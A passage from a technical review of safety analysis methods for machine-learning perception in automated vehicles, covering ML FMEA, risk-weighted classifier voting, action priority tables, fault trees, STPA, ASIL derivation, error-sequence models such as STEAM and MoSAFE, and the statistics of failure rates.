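*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, applies FMEA to the way developers build a model. The paper comes from the self-driving technology developer Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland. It adapts process FMEA, which manufacturers use to find how a production step can go wrong.

They divide development into eleven steps: collecting data requests, collecting data, ingesting it (importing it into storage), validating it, preprocessing it, training the model, tuning it, analysing it, deploying it, validating it and analysing feedback from use. For each step they list possible failures and countermeasures, for example:

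| Step | Possible failure | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | Requests come late, and the data show the wrong season | Specify season, place and time of day |
| Ingest data | Camera and laser data are out of step | Time-stamp and synchronise the sensors |
| Deploy model | The model goes on learning in use and changes without validation | Switch off learning in use |
| Validate model | The test data depend on the training data | Collect an independent test set |
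| Analyse feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor the data and set safety indicators |

This level of detail helps with the dusk example. "Too few dusk images" could mean that nobody requested them, that the recording crew went home before dusk, or that a cleaning program deleted dark images as faulty. Each cause requires a change at a different step. A fourth failure, validation on a test set without dusk images, would explain why nobody noticed the gap.

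The worksheet template comes with failure modes, causes and countermeasures filled in, but the team has to supply the severity, occurrence and detection ratings. Schmitt and colleagues leave an applied example to future work, so there is no evidence yet that teams who use the template find more problems. Some countermeasures fit their causes only loosely. For inadequate feature engineering, meaning a poor choice of the quantities computed from the raw data, the template recommends documenting every transformation, which makes a mistake easier to trace but does not prevent it.

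Severity is harder to rate for a process step than for a detector. Deleting dark images may be disastrous for a pedestrian detector but harmless for a network that only works in tunnels with constant lighting, so the team has to trace each process failure through to the product. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues suggest a structure for this in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. For an underwater vehicle, they analyse the whole system, the development of its learned components and the inside of the network separately, then link the results. They call problems at the two lower levels "latent hazards", because a labelling mistake can't cause a collision until it affects what the vehicle does.

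### Using FMEA to weight votes

In both applications so far, the ratings only help people set priorities. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) builds the ratings into the software. It combines three traffic sign classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, and gives more weight to those whose mistakes are less dangerous.

Their worksheet lists eight failure modes, including no output, delay and a blocked camera, but the calculation uses only one, reading one sign as another. They drop the detection rating, on the grounds that the system works in real time, and define risk as probability times severity. For every pair of a true and a predicted sign, they choose one of three severity levels, with scores of 0, 1 and 10. A speed limit of 30 read as 80 gets a 10. The risk score of a network is

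*R* = Σ *P*ᵢⱼ × *S*ᵢⱼ,

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of all test images that show sign *i* and that the network reads as sign *j*, and *S*ᵢⱼ is the severity score. A network with 17 severe and 27 minor errors in 6,315 images has a risk score of (17 × 10 + 27 × 1)/6,315, or about 0.031.

Each network's weight is inversely proportional to its risk score. Gao and colleagues calculated the weights on half of a public test set of 12,630 images and evaluated the system on the other half. The weights were 0.13 for AlexNet, 0.30 for VGG16 and 0.57 for EfficientNetB0.

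The system multiplies each network's class probabilities by its weight and adds them up. With these weights, a simple vote would always follow EfficientNetB0, because it outweighs the other two together. Suppose EfficientNetB0 gives 0.55 to "80" and 0.45 to "30", while the other two both give 0.9 to "30". The total for "30" is 0.57 × 0.45 + 0.43 × 0.9, or about 0.64, so the two weaker networks correct the strongest one when its confidence is low.

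Gao and colleagues evaluated the method on two different random splits of the test set.

| Method | Severe errors, split 1 | Minor errors, split 1 | Severe errors, split 2 | Minor errors, split 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 17 | 27 | 16 | 25 |
| Majority vote | 17 | 56 | 16 | 60 |
| Sum of probabilities, unweighted | 14 | 47 | 15 | 52 |
| Sum with weights from GPT-4o | 13 | 42 | 14 | 45 |
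| Sum with weights from the FMEA | 11 | 24 | 14 | 28 |

On the first split, the FMEA weights reduced severe errors from 17 to 11 compared with the best single network. On the second, severe errors fell only from 16 to 14, and minor errors rose by three. These differences amount to a few images out of 6,315. Weights chosen by the language model GPT-4o led to the same number of severe errors as the FMEA weights on the second split, but a larger number of minor errors.

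The benefit was larger when Gao and colleagues altered the images with projected gradient descent, an attack that adjusts the pixels step by step to cause errors. At the weaker of two attack strengths, EfficientNetB0 made 118 severe errors and the weighted system made 48, though the weighted system still misread 38% of the signs.

The severity scores are open to question. A stop sign read as a general danger warning gets 0, even though a car that slows down for a warning may still drive through the junction. A "go right" sign read as a speed limit of 120 also gets 0. These errors add nothing to the risk score, however often they occur. But the method has an advantage over ordinary FMEA because its occurrence values are measured frequencies. Twice as many errors of one kind add twice as much risk, so the multiplication has a clear meaning. The severity scores are still a value judgement, but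 an explicit one, that one severe error is as bad as ten minor ones.

### What is wrong with the risk priority number

An ordinary RPN lacks this clear meaning because all three ratings are ordinal. They rank cases but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad.

The choice of numbers can decide the ranking. If Pitale and colleagues had used a severity scale that runs from 1 to 9 and then jumps to 20, the order of severities would be the same, but the physically impossible manoeuvre would score 20 × 5 × 3 = 300 and rank above the hallucination at 252. Similarly, if each step on the occurrence scale stood for ten times as many failures, going from 5 to 7 would mean a hundredfold increase in failures but raise the RPN by only 40%.

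Multiplying the ratings can also let a small disagreement about one of them change the RPN too much. For hallucination from quantized activations, raising the detection rating from 4 to 5 adds 63 to the RPN, while raising the severity rating from 9 to 10 adds only 28. Detection is probably the harder of the two to judge.

An RPN can take only 120 different values, because it is the product of three whole numbers from 1 to 10. No value falls between 900 and 1,000, for example. Very different failures can share a value. A missed pedestrian rated 10 × 4 × 3 and a flickering dashboard symbol rated 3 × 10 × 4 both score 120, so a team that acts on everything above 100 would treat them alike.

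In their worksheet, Pitale and colleagues rank every row with severity 9 above every row with severity 10. This can be right, because a slightly less severe failure can be the greater risk if it happens much more often. But the severity ratings are doubtful. In the AIAG/VDA handbook, 10 means danger to people and 9 means a breach of regulations. Pitale and colleagues give phantom objects a 9 because sudden evasive manoeuvres could cause severe accidents, which would be a 10 on the handbook's scale.

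### Action priority

The AIAG/VDA handbook replaced the RPN with an action priority of high, medium or low. Engineers look it up in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. If the priority is high, the team has to find a measure or document why the existing controls are enough. This is the part of the table for severities of 9 and 10:

| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
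|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

By this table, all eight of Pitale and colleagues' rows start with high priority, including the corrupted data with an RPN of only 80. After mitigation, the four rows with severity 10 drop to medium. The other four stay high because their occurrence ratings are 6 or 7, and at those ratings even perfect detection doesn't change the priority. The hallucination from quantized activations stays high even though its RPN fell by 75%. A team using the table would have to make hallucinations rarer or explain why adding a monitor is enough.

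The table avoids multiplying ordinal scores, but it still depends on expert ratings, and a one-point change in a rating can move the priority by more than one level. In the dusk example, the final ratings of 10, 3 and 4 give a low priority. If the team had rated occurrence at 4 instead of 3, the priority would be high, skipping medium. Experts can hardly tell a 3 from a 4 by judgement alone, so a rating this close to a threshold needs support from measured failure rates.

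### Failures that the car can catch while driving

In a design FMEA, the detection rating describes how well tests find a problem before release. Monitors that work while the car is driving need different ratings, so the handbook has a supplementary version for monitoring and system response, FMEA-MSR. According to VDA, it replaces the occurrence rating with a rating of how often the failure occurs in customer use, and the detection rating with one of how well the vehicle monitors for the failure and responds. These two ratings and severity determine the action priority.

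FMEA-MSR can also change the severity rating. Suppose the detector misses a person, but the radar detects something in the car's path and the software slows the car as a precaution. If this works, the effect is an unexpected loss of speed instead of a collision, and the team can rate that milder effect. The monitoring rating has to reflect how reliably the radar detects the object and whether the car slows down in time. Pitale and colleagues' policy monitor would fit FMEA-MSR better than a design FMEA because the monitor checks the model during the drive.

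VDA points out that FMEA-MSR covers only known and defined operating states and does not make malfunctions rarer. This is a serious limit for a pedestrian detector. If neither the camera software nor the radar registers the person, a monitor comparing the two finds no disagreement, and the drive looks normal until the collision.

### Fault trees

An FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, and Younus and colleagues report that it often misses unexpected interactions between components. Fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event, is better at finding combinations of failures. Engineers connect the possible causes with OR gates, where one cause is enough, and AND gates, where all of them must occur together. They then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the event.

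For example, the open-source braking system SMIRK brakes only if the radar finds an object, the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network classifies the image as familiar and a rule check finds nothing implausible. The fault tree for "the car does not brake for a person" therefore has an OR gate, and an error at any of the four stages is a cut set by itself. The tree for ghost braking has an AND gate, because all four stages must accept a false pedestrian.

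If each stage wrongly blocked 1% of real pedestrians, independently of the others, the system would miss 3.9% of them (1 − 0.99⁴). If each stage wrongly let through 1% of false pedestrians, only one in 100 million would cause ghost braking. This second rate is far too low, because a single cause can get past all four stages. For example, a life-size advertising figure on a metal stand reflects radar, looks like a person to the detector, resembles the training images and stands on the ground as people do. VDA recommends a separate common cause analysis to find such cases. An FMEA could list the advertising figure as a cause in the detector's row, but that row would not show that it also defeats the other checks.

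Traditional fault trees would show an end-to-end driving model as a single node. Pitale and colleagues split this node into internal failures, such as wrong forecasts, then redraw the tree with their monitors added. In the new tree, failures that could previously cause an accident alone do so only if a monitor also fails. The monitors help less if the same unfamiliar scene makes both the driving model and the monitor fail.

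According to VDA, engineers usually can't calculate probabilities in a fault tree for software, because there are no sound failure statistics. A fault tree also shows only the causes of the event at its top, so the tree for missed pedestrians doesn't show what causes ghost braking.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Accidents can also happen when every component does its job. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for these cases by treating the vehicle as a set of control loops. As VDA describes it, a team defines the losses it wants to prevent, draws a model of who or what controls what, looks for unsafe control actions and turns each one into a safety requirement. For the brake command in a car that also has a driver, the unsafe control actions could include:

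| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The car does not brake for a person |
| Given when not needed | The car brakes for a shadow |
| Given too late or too strongly | The car brakes fully with a lorry close behind, when gentler braking would have been enough |
| Given under the wrong conditions | The car brakes hard while the driver is already swerving round the person on a wet road |

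An FMEA of the detector would find the first two, because they follow from a missing box and a false one. The last two can happen even with a perfect detector. The lorry case leads to a requirement to adjust the braking force, which the first release of SMIRK could not do because it always braked fully.

The control model also includes the feedback each controller receives. If the braking function leaves the conditions it was designed for at dusk and the driver gets no signal, the driver may keep relying on it. The detector's worksheet would have no row for this problem, because informing the driver is not one of the detector's functions.

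VDA warns that STPA takes much longer to document than classical methods and requires a detailed understanding of the system. STPA also produces no risk ratings, so a team that wants to rank the results has to add an FMEA. The team would then have to rate the lorry and the missing signal for severity, occurrence and detection, and would face the same difficulties as with the missed pedestrian at dusk.

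## Criticality: which output errors can cause harm

An FMEA worksheet has one set of ratings for each cause of a missed pedestrian. But the same missed detection may delay braking by a harmless tenth of a second or lead to a death, depending on the car's speed, the distance to the pedestrian and how many more frames the detector misses. Engineers therefore have to analyse situations as well as failure modes to know which errors matter.

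### What criticality measures

Criticality is how much a given failure mode, in a given situation, contributes to the risk of harm. ISO 26262 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) restates it. For a missed pedestrian, the probability of harm is a product of three factors:

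P(harm) = P(situation) × P(error pattern | situation) × P(harm | error pattern, situation).

The vertical bar means "given". The situation might be a person stepping out from behind a parked van, and the error pattern might be seven missed frames in a row. The last factor is then the chance that the car hits and injures the person. Engineers can account for severity by calculating the product separately for light, severe and fatal injuries.

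Severity describes only how bad the harm would be. A detector's error rate is related to how likely that harm is, but it is usually an average over single frames and all situations, most of them harmless. An ASIL sets how rigorously engineers must guard against a malfunction, and they derive it without using the detector's error rate.

### How a HARA produces an ASIL

A HARA starts from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Engineers combine a malfunction, such as a failure to brake, with a driving situation, such as a person crossing a street in town. They rate this hazardous event for severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), for exposure up to E4, and for controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Exposure does not include how often the malfunction occurs.

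ISO 26262 then assigns the ASIL. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), adding the three ratings is enough to determine it. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. An event with a lower sum, or with a zero in any rating, gets no ASIL.

*SaSeVAL* (2021), which presents a method for validating safety and security together, contains a complete example. A car is driving itself towards roadworks, and the function that should warn the driver and hand back control does nothing, so the car crashes into them. Exposure is rated 3, severity 3 because workers may be injured or killed, and controllability 3 because the driver isn't supposed to monitor the road in automated mode. The sum is 9, so the event gets ASIL C. If the driver had to watch the road and the engineers rated controllability 2 instead, the event would get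 ASIL B.

Controllability is hard to judge. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that assist with HARAs, found that the models often misjudged whether a driver could avoid the harm, and one such error can change the ASIL. The models also tended to leave out details that affect the likelihood of a collision, such as a slippery road or a bend.

According to the 2018 paper, the controllability rating generally rises to C3 from Level 3 upwards because the person in the car may be unable to intervene. The ASIL then depends only on severity and exposure.

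SMIRK's developers rate ghost braking as less severe than a missed pedestrian, but it can cause a rear-end collision, as Molloy and McDermid point out. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) rates such a collision S2, assuming that the people behind wear seat belts and brake instinctively. A hazard rated S2 can reach ASIL C at most, because its severity, exposure and controllability classes add up to no more than 9. The paper rates unpredictable swerving into other traffic S3.

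An ASIL applies only to malfunctions. For functional insufficiencies, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian without malfunctioning, *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) reuses the hazards from the HARA but not their ASILs. Engineers still need to find out which detector errors lead to each hazard.

### How many missed frames a car can afford

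Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, when a person standing in its lane becomes visible 30 metres ahead. The car can brake at 7 m/s², and braking begins half a second after the camera takes the first frame in which the detector finds the person. The distances are:

- braking: *v*²/(2*a*) = 13.9²/(2 × 7) ≈ 13.8 metres
- system delay: 0.5 × 13.9 ≈ 6.9 metres
- left over: 30 − 13.8 − 6.9 = 9.3 metres, which the car covers in 0.67 seconds.

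The camera takes ten frames per second. If the network misses the person in the first six frames after they become visible, the car loses 0.6 seconds and stops about 0.9 metres short of them. After seven missed frames, it hits the person at about 9 km/h. Ten missed frames raise the impact speed to 29 km/h and 13 raise it to 40 km/h, so a longer run of missed frames makes a collision more severe as well as more likely.

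The limit is less exact in practice. If the person appears just after the camera has taken a frame, almost a tenth of a second passes before the next one, so six misses can be too many. The limit also changes greatly with speed and road surface. The table holds the distance at 30 metres and the delay at half a second.

| Speed | Braking | Time left over | Missed frames the car can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
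| 30 km/h | 7 m/s² | 2.50 s | 25 |
| 40 km/h | 7 m/s² | 1.41 s | 14 |
| 50 km/h | 7 m/s² | 0.67 s | 6 |
| 50 km/h, wet road | 5 m/s² | 0.27 s | 2 |
| 60 km/h | 7 m/s² | 0.11 s | 1 |

A detector that misses 10% of people per frame has an average recall (the share of people it finds) of 90%. If its misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability that it misses a person in all of the first seven frames is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. If it always misses the same tenth of people, the probability is one in ten. The risk of a collision therefore differs by a factor of a million at the same average recall.

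Real detectors are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose 2% of people wear dark coats and the detector misses them in 90% of frames, independently from frame to frame. If it misses everyone else in 8.4% of frames, the overall miss rate is still 10%. The probability of seven misses in a row is about 0.02 × 0.9⁷, or one in a hundred, and almost all of these cases involve people in dark coats. To assess criticality, engineers therefore need to know how the misses are distributed over people and time, as well as the average recall.

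### Error sequences in STEAM

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) turns this kind of calculation into a general method. STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model, extends the causal chain in ISO 21448. That chain links a functional insufficiency to hazardous behaviour but does not describe how errors follow one another in time.

STEAM therefore describes a component's errors as sequences. A hazardous error pattern is a class of sequences that can make the vehicle behave dangerously, for example "at least 19 missed frames out of 150". A hazardous behaviour pattern describes the vehicle's behaviour in the same way, for example "no braking for at least two seconds in total". One pattern can cover a huge number of sequences, so engineers do not have to assess each sequence separately.

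What counts as an error depends on the component. A detector's output is wrong if it differs from what is there. A motion predictor's forecast cannot be checked this way when it is made, because the outcome is not yet known, so an error might instead be leaving out a plausible future, such as another car turning.

STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by two criteria: whether they affect the sensor input, and whether they affect how bad behaviour turns into harm. For a car that fails to brake, the sorting could look like this:

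| | Affects the camera image | Does not affect the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Affects the harm | An obstacle in the lane | Road friction |
| Does not affect the harm | The obstacle's colour | Conditions that engineers can ignore |

Engineers need only the conditions that affect the harm to work out how severe a failure to brake would be. The obstacle's colour becomes relevant later, when they estimate how often the detector misses it. Because the two steps are separate, they can reuse the severity analysis when they replace the detector.

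### Working backwards from a crash with MoSAFE

MoSAFE, the Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors, finds the hazardous patterns. Czarnecki and Kuwajima demonstrate it with a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary car 117.5 metres ahead. Normally the moving car brakes gently at 1 m/s² and stops five metres behind the other after 15 seconds. The driving software repeatedly computes the deceleration it needs,

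*a* = *v*²/(2(*d* − 5)),

where *d* is the distance in metres, and it can brake at up to 8 m/s². The analysis has five steps:

1. **Model the intended behaviour.** Engineers describe the car's motion and driving policy in equations and check that the car stops safely if every component works.
2. **Inject the bad behaviour.** They interrupt the braking in the model and compute the shortest total interruption that leads to each impact speed. Splitting an interruption into several parts makes it less harmful, so they need to analyse only continuous ones. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, but a single well-timed interruption of 2.39 seconds does the same.
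3. **Assign severity classes.** Crash statistics link the impact speed to the likely injuries.
4. **Trace the behaviour back through the software.** For each component, engineers work out which inputs would produce the dangerous output. The driving policy stops braking whenever the tracking software reports no obstacle. The tracking software can bridge missed detections but never adds any, so a crash needs at least as many missed frames as time steps without braking.
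5. **Stop at the neural network.** Nobody can work out in the same way which images would make the network miss the car. Engineers instead test how often the hazardous pattern occurs, separately for different types of vehicle, road and weather.

The third step gives these ranges:

| Severity | Impact speed | Shortest total time without braking |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Up to 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) | 1.97–2.29 s |
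| S1 | 5.3–7.8 m/s (28 km/h) | 2.29–2.76 s |
| S2 | 7.8–10.3 m/s (37 km/h) | 2.76–3.57 s |
| S3 | 10.3–15 m/s (54 km/h) | 3.57–7.83 s |

The classes apply to front-seat occupants wearing seat belts in the moving car. A pedestrian hit at 19 km/h has no such protection, so braking for pedestrians would need its own speed ranges.

With ten time steps per second, the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 19 steps. If the detector misses the stationary car in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames, these misses cannot cause a crash in the model, no matter when they occur. With 19 or more, a crash is possible but not certain, because the misses may occur at harmless moments. The method uses this criterion because it is simple, even though it overestimates the danger.

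Engineers can define stricter patterns for crashes "of at least S1", "of at least S2" and so on. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) justifies "at least" by noting that the probability of a light injury or worse rises steadily with impact speed, while the probability of a light injury alone eventually falls because injuries become more serious. Counting only light injuries could therefore make a faster crash look less harmful.

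### How well the model matched a simulated car

Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared the analysis with WISE-ADS, a complete driving system that uses a neural network to find objects in laser-scanner data. After they adjusted the model to this system's reaction times and braking, it predicted that the car could tolerate 16 missed frames in a row. The tracking software would bridge nine of them, and the car could make up for the other seven by braking harder.

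They then ran the real software in a detailed simulator and made the detector miss between 23 and 27 consecutive frames at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each number. At 23 misses there were no collisions, at 24 the car crashed in 17% of runs, and at 27 it always crashed. The model was cautious mainly because it assumed the car would accelerate as hard as possible while it detected no obstacle, whereas the simulated car accelerated more gently.

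They derive from this a requirement that limits the probability of the detector having 24 or more misses within 56 frames, the time the car normally needs to stop. The threshold of 24 comes from the simulator, but the model guarantees safety only up to 16 misses. Zero collisions in 100 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. A cautious team might therefore limit the probability of 17 or more misses until it has run more simulations.

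ISO 21448 asks engineers to identify triggering conditions, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this may be neither feasible nor necessary for assuring safety. An engineer may never learn whether a person's coat, the background or image noise caused a miss, but can still measure how often a hazardous pattern occurs at dusk. Their argument holds for the overall risk if dark coats are as common in the test recordings as on the road. A team that recorded only in summer may have too few dark coats in its data and underestimate the risk, and a list of known triggering conditions would help it notice the gap.

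The method relies on components exchanging data that engineers can understand, such as a list of detected objects. An end-to-end driving model may pass on only internal numbers, so engineers cannot trace a crash back through it in the same way. Even in a modular system, complex traffic may require simulation instead of equations. Where the analysis works, engineers can use the resulting limits in ISCaP, a template that links a vehicle's safety requirements to those of its perception components.

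### Errors that never affect the car's path

Many output errors cause no harm because later software masks them. The tracking software in WISE-ADS masks short gaps in detection by continuing to track an object when the detector loses it. But this can also make it track a false object after a single wrong detection, unless the software waits for confirmation first. Bridging longer gaps can therefore reduce missed braking but increase braking for objects that aren't there.

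Repeated measurement can also mask an error. In the approach to the stationary car, Czarnecki and Kuwajima reduced the computed braking by 14% throughout. As the approaching car got closer than planned, it computed that it had to brake harder, and it stopped less than 2.5 centimetres too far forward. Even with a 50% reduction, it would stop less than two metres too far forward, well within the five-metre gap.

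The computed braking depends on the square of the speed, so underestimating the speed by 29% halves it. A large but steady error can thus be less dangerous than losing the object entirely for two or three seconds. However, the car in this example has more than 100 metres to correct itself, much more than it would have if a person stepped out 30 metres ahead.

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied masking in two industrial driving systems, from Nvidia and Baidu. They injected random faults for several weeks and found none that endangered the car. Their tool, DriveFI, uses a probabilistic model to select the faults and moments most likely to cause danger, and found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours.

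These results fit the later experiment on openpilot, in which random flips of sign bits caused no collisions but a targeted search found many harmful flips. Dangerous faults appear to be rare and concentrated in particular situations, such as when another car is close, so several weeks of random testing may not include one.

A low rate of harmful random faults is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tests include situations in which the car has little time or space to recover. The same applies to missed detections. Randomly deleting bounding boxes from a quiet motorway drive will produce mostly harmless errors, but deleting the box around a person in front of the car at the last moment to brake could cause a collision.

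### Metrics that weight errors by their consequences

Ordinary detection scores count every missed person equally. A simple alternative is to weight each miss by the deceleration the car needs to stop in time, using a variant of the MoSAFE formula:

*a* = *v*²/(2(*d* − *vt*)),

where *t* is the system delay. At 50 km/h with a delay of half a second, a person 60 metres ahead requires 1.8 m/s², a person at 30 metres 4.2 m/s² and a person at 21 metres 6.9 m/s². The last value is almost the full braking power of the car in the earlier example, so missing this person even briefly is much more critical.

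The weight depends on distance and speed, but not direction. A person 21 metres ahead on the pavement gets the same weight as one at the same distance in the lane. Engineers could count only people whose forecast path crosses the car's, but an error in the forecast could then exclude someone the car might hit.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, measure directly how detection errors change the planned path. They run a learned planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each time, it returns a probability for every place where the car could be at future moments. Their metric, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

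PKL = Σₜ Σₓ *p*ₜ(*x*) log(*p*ₜ(*x*)/*q*ₜ(*x*)),

where *p*ₜ(*x*) is the probability of place *x* at time *t* with the true objects, and *q*ₜ(*x*) is the same probability with the detected ones. If the detection errors do not change the plan, the score is zero.

As a simplified example, suppose the planner only chooses between stopping and driving on. Given the true objects, it assigns stopping a probability of 0.9. When the detector misses a pedestrian, this falls to 0.1. The score is 0.9 log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76 with natural logarithms. Missing a distant pedestrian whose presence raises the probability of stopping only from 0.01 to 0.02 gives a score of about 0.004.

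Philion and colleagues found that PKL gives less weight to errors about distant objects, although they built in no rule about distance. They also selected scenes in which PKL and standard metrics disagreed, and the people they asked sided with PKL 79% of the time. This is good evidence that PKL matches people's intuition about driving, but not that it predicts injuries.

PKL also does not measure severity. If a ghost pedestrian raises the probability of stopping from 0.1 to 0.9, the score is 1.76, the same as for the missed pedestrian. The score also depends on the planner. If the planner ignores pedestrians, the score would be zero when the detector misses one. Engineers can use such a metric to find errors worth examining, then judge the possible harm separately and check whether the errors persist over several frames.

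### Rating the limitations of a network

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) starts from a network's weaknesses instead of its errors. It assesses each of Sämann and colleagues' five categories for safety, using a HARA, and for security, using a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). TARA is the method of the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 and rates how much damage an attack could do and how feasible it is.

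Both assessments cover a camera-based perception module in a vehicle of at least Level 3. They start from the same system description and then proceed separately. The HARA identifies hazards and derives an ASIL and a safety goal for each limitation. The TARA identifies what an attacker could target, such as the sensor data or the network's outputs, then rates each threat and determines a response. For each limitation, the table gives the main hazard, an example threat and the highest security risk level.

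| Lack of | Hazard | Threat | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The car misses an object in unfamiliar conditions | An attacker places an unfamiliar object in front of the car | High |
| Efficiency | The car brakes or steers too late | Rapid changes in the scene slow down perception | Medium |
| Explainability | Failure modes stay hidden during operation | An attacker causes errors that are hard to trace | Medium |
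| Plausibility | A false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre | An attacker adds an object that makes no sense in the scene | Medium |
| Robustness | The network misclassifies an object | A sticker makes a vehicle look like an empty road | High |

Assessing safety and security together is useful because the same weakness can lead to both accidents and attacks. In an ordinary HARA, analysts consider how often a situation arises by itself, but an attacker can create the situation. A sticker that the network misclassifies as an empty road would almost never occur by chance, so it may be a low safety risk but a high security risk. Some measures can reduce both risks. For example, more varied training data may help with unusual objects whether or not somebody put them there on purpose.

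The ratings are less convincing than the workflow. Pavlitska and colleagues describe them as subjective and based on their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts. Some ratings also rest on different assumptions about the car. For false obstacles, controllability is C2 because the driver may regain control. For attacks on robustness, it is C3 because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. Any resulting difference in ASIL would partly come from these assumptions rather than from the network's limitations.

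They also rate inserting manipulated images into the training data as highly feasible for an attacker. This may be true of data collected from the internet or from many outside suppliers. A carmaker that records its own data and controls access to it would presumably be harder to attack, so the rating should depend on how the team obtains its data.

### Whether poor explainability can have an ASIL

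A more basic objection is that a HARA rates events at the level of the vehicle. For example, a car failing to brake for a person crossing the road can be rated for severity, exposure and controllability. The inability to explain a detector's decisions can't be rated this way, because it describes neither a movement of the car nor a situation. Pavlitska and colleagues include lack of explainability in the HARA, although they say it is not directly hazardous.

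Giving poor generalization an ASIL can be defended, because under ISO 26262 a component normally inherits the ASIL of the safety goal it could violate. If failing to brake for a pedestrian is an ASIL D event, the requirements on the detector can inherit ASIL D. The rating for poor generalization could likewise represent the worst event to which this weakness can contribute.

But this makes the rating useless for comparing limitations. Poor generalization, weak robustness and slow computation can all cause the car to hit a pedestrian, so all three would get the same ASIL. The ratings would differ only if engineers chose a different event for each limitation, and each rating would then describe the chosen event. The team still couldn't use the ASIL to determine whether collecting more data or using a faster network would prevent more collisions.

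Even this indirect approach does not fit explainability, because a lack of explainability does not by itself produce a wrong output. Two detectors that return identical boxes for every image cause the same collisions, even if engineers understand only one of them.

The objection is therefore correct about ASILs, but the HARA row still points to a real problem. Engineers who do not understand a detector may not notice that it misses people in dark coats for seven frames in a row, and may then underestimate how often it does so. The worksheet should record the missed person as the hazardous event, and poor explainability as a reason to doubt the estimated frequency.

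## How often failure modes occur and how often they are caught

Engineers need to know how often a failure mode occurs to rate how critical it is and to assign its occurrence rating in an FMEA. They can measure this frequency in tests, but target failure rates are often so low that direct testing would take decades. Redundant networks and monitors can shorten the tests if they do not fail on the same inputs as the network they back up.

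### A rate needs a unit and a domain

A 1% miss rate for pedestrians can mean at least two things. The detector may miss pedestrians in 1% of frames. At ten frames per second, with a pedestrian always in view, that is 360 misses an hour, most of them harmless. Or the detector may miss 1% of pedestrians throughout the car's approach, which puts those people in danger.

Converting a miss rate per encounter to a rate per hour requires knowing how many encounters occur per hour. At 5 × 10⁻⁸ misses per encounter, a car that meets two pedestrians an hour has a rate of 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, while a car that meets twenty an hour in a city centre has a rate of 10⁻⁶.

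Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, estimated a failure rate for a pedestrian detection system that combines a camera with a laser scanner. The system had an accuracy of 99.16% over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds of video. They calculated

λ = −ln(0.9916)/267 s ≈ 0.114 failures per hour.

This formula is correct if 0.9916 is the probability of getting through all 267 seconds without a failure. If it is the share of correct frames, the system got about 67 frames wrong. That is around 900 per hour, or about 8,000 times the published figure. The same table lists pedestrian crashes in the United States, at 1.13 per million vehicle hours, although a wrong frame and a crash are very different events. The crash figure is based on an assumed average speed of 97 km/h. At 50 km/h, the same number of crashes per kilometre would mean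 about half as many per hour.

A failure rate applies only to the conditions in which engineers measured it, since a network with a low average miss rate can still miss often at night. An occurrence rating should therefore name its operating domain, and a function used day and night may need a separate rating for each.

Published figures are of little help. According to Richter and colleagues, most carmakers do not publish their test data. They also reviewed an earlier list of failure probabilities. Its value for radar comes from a 1954 publication, and its values for cameras and laser scanners are described as arbitrary in their source.

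### What a test without failures proves

If a detector fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the probability of no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, engineers look for the value of *p* at which a test without failures would have had a chance of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore

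*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 encounters without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as 1%. This is only an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of encounters.

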